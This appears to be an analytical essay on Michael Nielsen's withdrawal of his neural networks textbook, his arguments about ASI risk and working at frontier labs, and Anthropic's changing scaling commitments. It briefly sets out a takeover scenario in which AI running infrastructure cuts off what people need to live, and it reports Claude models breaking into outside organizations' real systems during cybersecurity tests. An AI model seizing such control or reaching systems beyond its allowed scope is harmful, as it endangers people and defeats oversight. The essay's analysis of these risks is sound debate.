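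This is a serious problem for Nielsen's main example, aviation. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years, which Nielsen attributes to market demand for safety. Schliesser points out that the improvement also required aircraft certification, crash investigations and laws mandating better designs. If he is right, governments can move the line between market and non-market safety, for instance by making AI companies pay for harm to third parties. That would weaken Nielsen's theory but strengthen his call for new institutions.

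### Where loss of control fits

Nielsen regards a rogue ASI as one example of the wider danger from destructive power. He thinks the usual emphasis on rogue ASI does harm, because it leads people who find a machine takeover implausible to dismiss existential risk altogether and leads many who find one plausible to go into alignment.

The commenter who proposed the self-restraining ASI also pointed out that AI could kill everyone without any new technology. Companies might put it in charge of ordinary robots and infrastructure, and the systems might then act together to cut off what people need to live. The commenter anticipated that Nielsen might reply that the AI is itself the destructive technology, and objected that a recipe for ruin is supposed to be cheap. Nielsen largely concedes this in the postscript, where he writes that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive and so will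 not be a recipe for ruin, although he expects cheap versions to follow. Until they do, loss of control fits Bostrom's broader hypothesis better than Nielsen's.

Nielsen also claims that whether ASI escapes control isn't fundamental to how people should avert the risk. Another LessWrong commenter disagreed, arguing that if humans can control ASI, the best strategy is for companies and countries to coordinate its development, whereas otherwise the options include pausing, trying to make ASI benevolent from the start and preparing to live alongside it. A third commenter added that nobody is likely to stop the race between American and Chinese companies, and called alignment research the only organised effort to make its outcome good for humans. That overlooks the defensive and institutional work Nielsen recommends, though his own plan is thin and he writes "I wish I knew" when asked what to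 do instead.

Steve Byrnes, Nielsen's colleague at Astera, made the most direct objection from within the field. He wrote that if the world ends up with a singleton, a single ASI or authority that dominates everything else, then "alignment is the goal". Nielsen answered that alignment is still a subsidiary goal, comparing it to arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. The swimmer needs strong arms but will swim worse by training only them. He added that alignment work has probably brought a singleton closer while also making one less likely, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated". Nielsen's argument that guardrails are unstable assumes that many groups will build ASI. If only one system were in charge, there would be no rivals to remove the guardrails, and the outcome would depend on how well its makers had aligned it.

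## Why did Nielsen withdraw the neural networks book, and how did people respond?

On Friday 27 November 2026, Nielsen took the neural networks book offline and put a signed note in its place. Winer (2026) reported in *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years* that every chapter's address now leads to a short notice that links to the note. Nielsen removed the book's code from his GitHub repository within the same 15 minutes.

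Nielsen says he withdrew the book because he thinks the frontier labs are "knowingly endangering all of humanity" and he does not want to help train people to contribute to their work, "even in a very small way". When he wrote the book, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive much later.

In a long footnote, Nielsen works out why he was wrong. In 2015 he weakly expected neural networks to lead to AGI with only a modest number of further deep ideas, and he thinks that technical guess has held up. But he underestimated the money. He had imagined that people might raise hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, to build AI in the mid-2020s, and the actual figure will soon be hundreds of billions and probably trillions. He was off by a factor of about a thousand, or ten doublings. Under Moore's law, by which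 computer chips have tended to double in power every 18 months to two years, ten doublings take 15 to 20 years, and Nielsen concludes that the money brought AGI and ASI forward by about that much. This assumes that a thousand times the money buys roughly a thousand times the computing power, and that computing power largely determines the date. He also wonders what could have kept the money away, and suggests poorer human eyesight, which would have slowed the development of the graphics chips that now train AI.

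### A century of problems in one year

Much of the note condenses his earlier essays, including the argument about matches and fire. The main addition is a thought experiment about speed. If ASI made technology advance 100 times faster while institutions and defences improved at their usual rate, a century of new technology would arrive in a year. Nielsen asks readers to imagine that the technological problems of the twentieth century, including the atomic and hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles, chemical and biological weapons, the ozone hole, acid rain and climate change, had all appeared in 1901. Governments eventually dealt well with some of these, but it took them decades. In the thought experiment, an equally difficult set would arrive in 1902, another in 1903, and so on. He believes the world would have become "extraordinarily unstable and eventually liable to collapse".

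The example is easier to grasp than the hand-drawn curves in his earlier essays, and it shows how a civilization could fail even if it could have managed each danger separately. But Nielsen simply assumes that the hundredfold figure is right and that defences do not speed up. As he says, the century's wonders would also have arrived all at once, and some of those were defences, such as new vaccines and satellites that can detect a missile launch. The thought experiment works best for dangers that only treaties, inspectors and new habits can contain, because faster invention does little to speed those up.

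Schliesser, who also questioned Nielsen's distinction between market and non-market safety, answered the thought experiment two days after the withdrawal. He pointed out that societies did deal with several of these dangers at once, despite political and ideological conflicts. He thinks it helped that a few imperial superpowers, where science had high status, could tell other countries what to do. He concludes that handling several existential risks at once is very hard but possible with enough time and leadership, though he sees little leadership in the present American government. His reply weakens the idea that simultaneous dangers must overwhelm a civilization, but it doesn't address the problem of speed, because governments had decades to respond as the historical dangers built up.

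Nielsen adds that replacing or upgrading humanity would not remove the danger. An AI civilization that outlived humanity would have to defend itself against the same destructive technologies, and so would people who enhanced their minds with brain-computer interfaces.

### The arithmetic of joining a lab

The second half of the note is about the people who build frontier AI. In earlier essays, Nielsen told safety researchers they would usually do more good elsewhere. He now calls joining a frontier lab "one of the worst life choices a person can make".

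Many people at the labs believe the danger is real. Nielsen quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave odds of between 10% and 25% for a civilization-wide catastrophe, though that need not mean extinction. Nielsen admits he simplifies this for the sake of the argument.

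He then describes how such a person might justify taking part. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which looks like a conclusive reason to refuse. But if the person thinks somebody will build the technology regardless, they can treat those deaths as the baseline and hold each participant responsible only for the difference they make. If a more careful lab cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, joining it saves 80 million lives in expectation. Nielsen finds this argument "horrific" but grants it some surface plausibility.

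The same arithmetic applies if joining does harm. If a new recruit speeds up the race and raises the risk from 10% to 11%, expected deaths rise by 80 million, to 880 million. Someone equally likely to raise or lower the risk by that much saves no lives in expectation, so a recruit needs better than even odds of lowering it. If the possible harm is two percentage points and the possible benefit only one, the odds have to be better than two in three. Nielsen does not go through these cases, but they show why he says everything depends on whether the person really does reduce the risk.

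Nielsen argues that good intentions are not enough to show that a person's actions are driving the risk down. Neither is a job in technical alignment, since he thinks such work mostly speeds up the race. He proposes imagining an independent jury that represents humanity and asking whether the available evidence would convince it. He places the burden of proof on the labs, and his default answer is "a strong no". He believes that all or almost all the people now working on frontier AI would fail this test, and that no lab would come close to passing.

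Consent is his best reason for placing the burden there. People who jump off cliffs in wingsuits accept a danger to themselves, and he defends their freedom to do it. By their own estimates, people at the labs are running a much greater risk with everyone's lives, and nobody else has agreed to it. Ordinarily, whoever exposes others to danger should have to justify it. Drug companies, for example, must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

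Still, the outcome of this test depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. In 2023 Nielsen argued that neither side can produce conclusive evidence about the risk from ASI. If so, a jury could hardly be sure whether one employee, or even one company, raises or lowers the risk, and whoever has to prove the case will lose. A jury that thought ASI was inevitable might also want to know what would happen if the most careful people left. Nielsen answers that mutual restraint is possible, though difficult, and that people have put vastly less effort into it than into building AI. He is also unpersuaded that a democracy should get to ASI before an authoritarian state does, because he thinks the democracy would only lead humanity to disaster first.

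### The charges against Anthropic and OpenAI

Nielsen does not review the evidence in detail, since he thinks the labs have to make the case. But he accuses all of them of feeding the race and breaking crucial promises, using examples from Anthropic.

The best supported one concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with plans for the company and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In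 an appendix, it makes a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly in the lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them.

Nielsen is therefore right that Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge, though he leaves out the conditional one. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge before the problem it cited had appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider its commitments broken. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

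Nielsen writes that Anthropic has "since repeatedly confirmed its commitment to race", and cites its co-founder Jared Kaplan on competitors "blazing ahead". But Kaplan was explaining why the company dropped its pledge in February. In the same interview with *TIME*, which Futurism quotes, he said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". His comments are therefore not further evidence that Anthropic is committed to racing. Amodei has called for frontier development to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that Nielsen quotes for another purpose. A company can ask everyone to slow down and keep racing until they do, but Amodei's call makes Anthropic's position less simple than Nielsen's note suggests.

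Nielsen's other example of a broken promise is weaker. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A year later it described Claude 3 Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence", words that also appear in *Anthropic Releases Claude 3 Generative AI Models Claiming to Beat GPT-4* (2024). Both quotations are accurate, but the first explains a policy on publishing research and the second advertises a product. The 2023 essay also says that Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In it, Anthropic promised only to be "thoughtful" about showing off frontier capabilities. Claude 3 showed a clear change of attitude, but it did not break an explicit promise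 in that essay.

Other people recall firmer assurances. A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a forum posting of the essay, wrote that an Anthropic employee had described a plan to stay near the front of the race but not lead it, so as not to speed it up. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the EA Forum, relays the charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. These accounts support Nielsen's reading, but they are second-hand.

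He also points to Anthropic's security record. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models got into the real systems of outside organizations. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September. According to Winer, a set-up error had connected the test environments to the internet. The argument for joining a lab depends on that lab being safer than its rivals, and these incidents don't show that Anthropic is.

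The note is personal in places. When someone accused Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, of helping to create a monster, he replied that it was "always going to be this way". Nielsen takes this as typical of people who blame the system while keeping the rewards. He compares Amodei to a seller of matches who thinks he should also be the fire chief. When someone called for a person at Anthropic to go to jail, Clinton replied "prosecute cybercrime". Nielsen contrasts this with the company's own break-ins and remarks that prosecution is apparently for other people. A footnote credits that line to Claude.

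Nielsen says much less about OpenAI. He writes that "similar criticisms can be made" of it, and adds a footnote about the homeless people near both companies' offices. He does not believe that organizations which neglect people so close by will take care of humanity after ASI. He acknowledges that some readers find this argument unconvincing, and it has little bearing on whether the labs raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. He names no broken promise by OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so his verdict on every frontier lab goes further than the evidence in the note.

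### The labs' case for taking part

The companies had given their reasons well before Nielsen's note. Nielsen quotes Amodei as writing, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

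Anthropic also gave a scientific reason in 2023. It argued that researchers have to study the most capable systems because some of the most serious dangers might appear only near human level, and safety methods such as Constitutional AI work only on large models. Too much caution, it said, would leave the most safety-minded teams working on models far behind the frontier. The company acknowledged that research motivated by safety could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the choice "a balancing act".

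Neither reason shows that Anthropic has lowered the risk. Its post on the 2026 policy change contains better evidence. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that these policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. GovAI likewise describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation. Nielsen does not discuss this influence, though it is relevant and works outside the AI systems, through the laws and institutions he wants people to build.

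The same post contains evidence for the other side. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but its tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The post adds that government action has been slow and that the laws it mentions require developers to write and publish their safety frameworks. Such laws are useful, but nobody has weighed their benefit against how much Anthropic's competition sped up the field, so the change from 10% to 9% is no better proven than a change to 11%.

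### Reactions, and the copies that remain

By the next morning, a thread about the withdrawal on the technology forum Hacker News had passed 500 points and 300 comments. In *Michael Nielsen Takes Down His Free Deep Learning Textbook*, Faisal (2026) described the thread's readers as split. Some saw the withdrawal as a principled warning. Others objected that removing an introduction to backpropagation harms self-taught learners far more than it slows any lab. Faisal adds that Nielsen accepts the harm to students, but the note does not mention it.

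Schliesser agreed with Nielsen about the labs, which he thinks are run by accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. But he called the withdrawal "a bit late in the day". Nielsen asked people to stay away from the labs, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had made a similar request in October, in an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) connects the letter with efforts to buy time for safer designs and for regulation.

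The book's Creative Commons licence lets anyone share the text with credit for noncommercial purposes, and Nielsen cannot revoke it for people who keep to its terms. The Internet Archive holds copies of the chapters from as recently as mid-November. The free textbook library LibreTexts has carried its own version, which includes *On the future of neural networks*. On the morning after the withdrawal, the code repository had 7,118 forks, which are copies under other users' accounts. Deleting files from the original does not delete them from the forks. A determined student can still find the text and code, and there are now many other ways to learn the subject.

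The withdrawal is likely to have only a tiny effect on the labs. In a footnote, Nielsen attributes the acceleration of AI to money, not to a larger supply of people who understand backpropagation, and frontier labs in 2026 have little trouble finding such people. He says only that he no longer wants to help, and doesn't claim that the withdrawal will slow anyone down. But beginners who follow old links to the first chapter, which taught handwritten digit recognition, now find a link to a note telling them not to work for a frontier lab.
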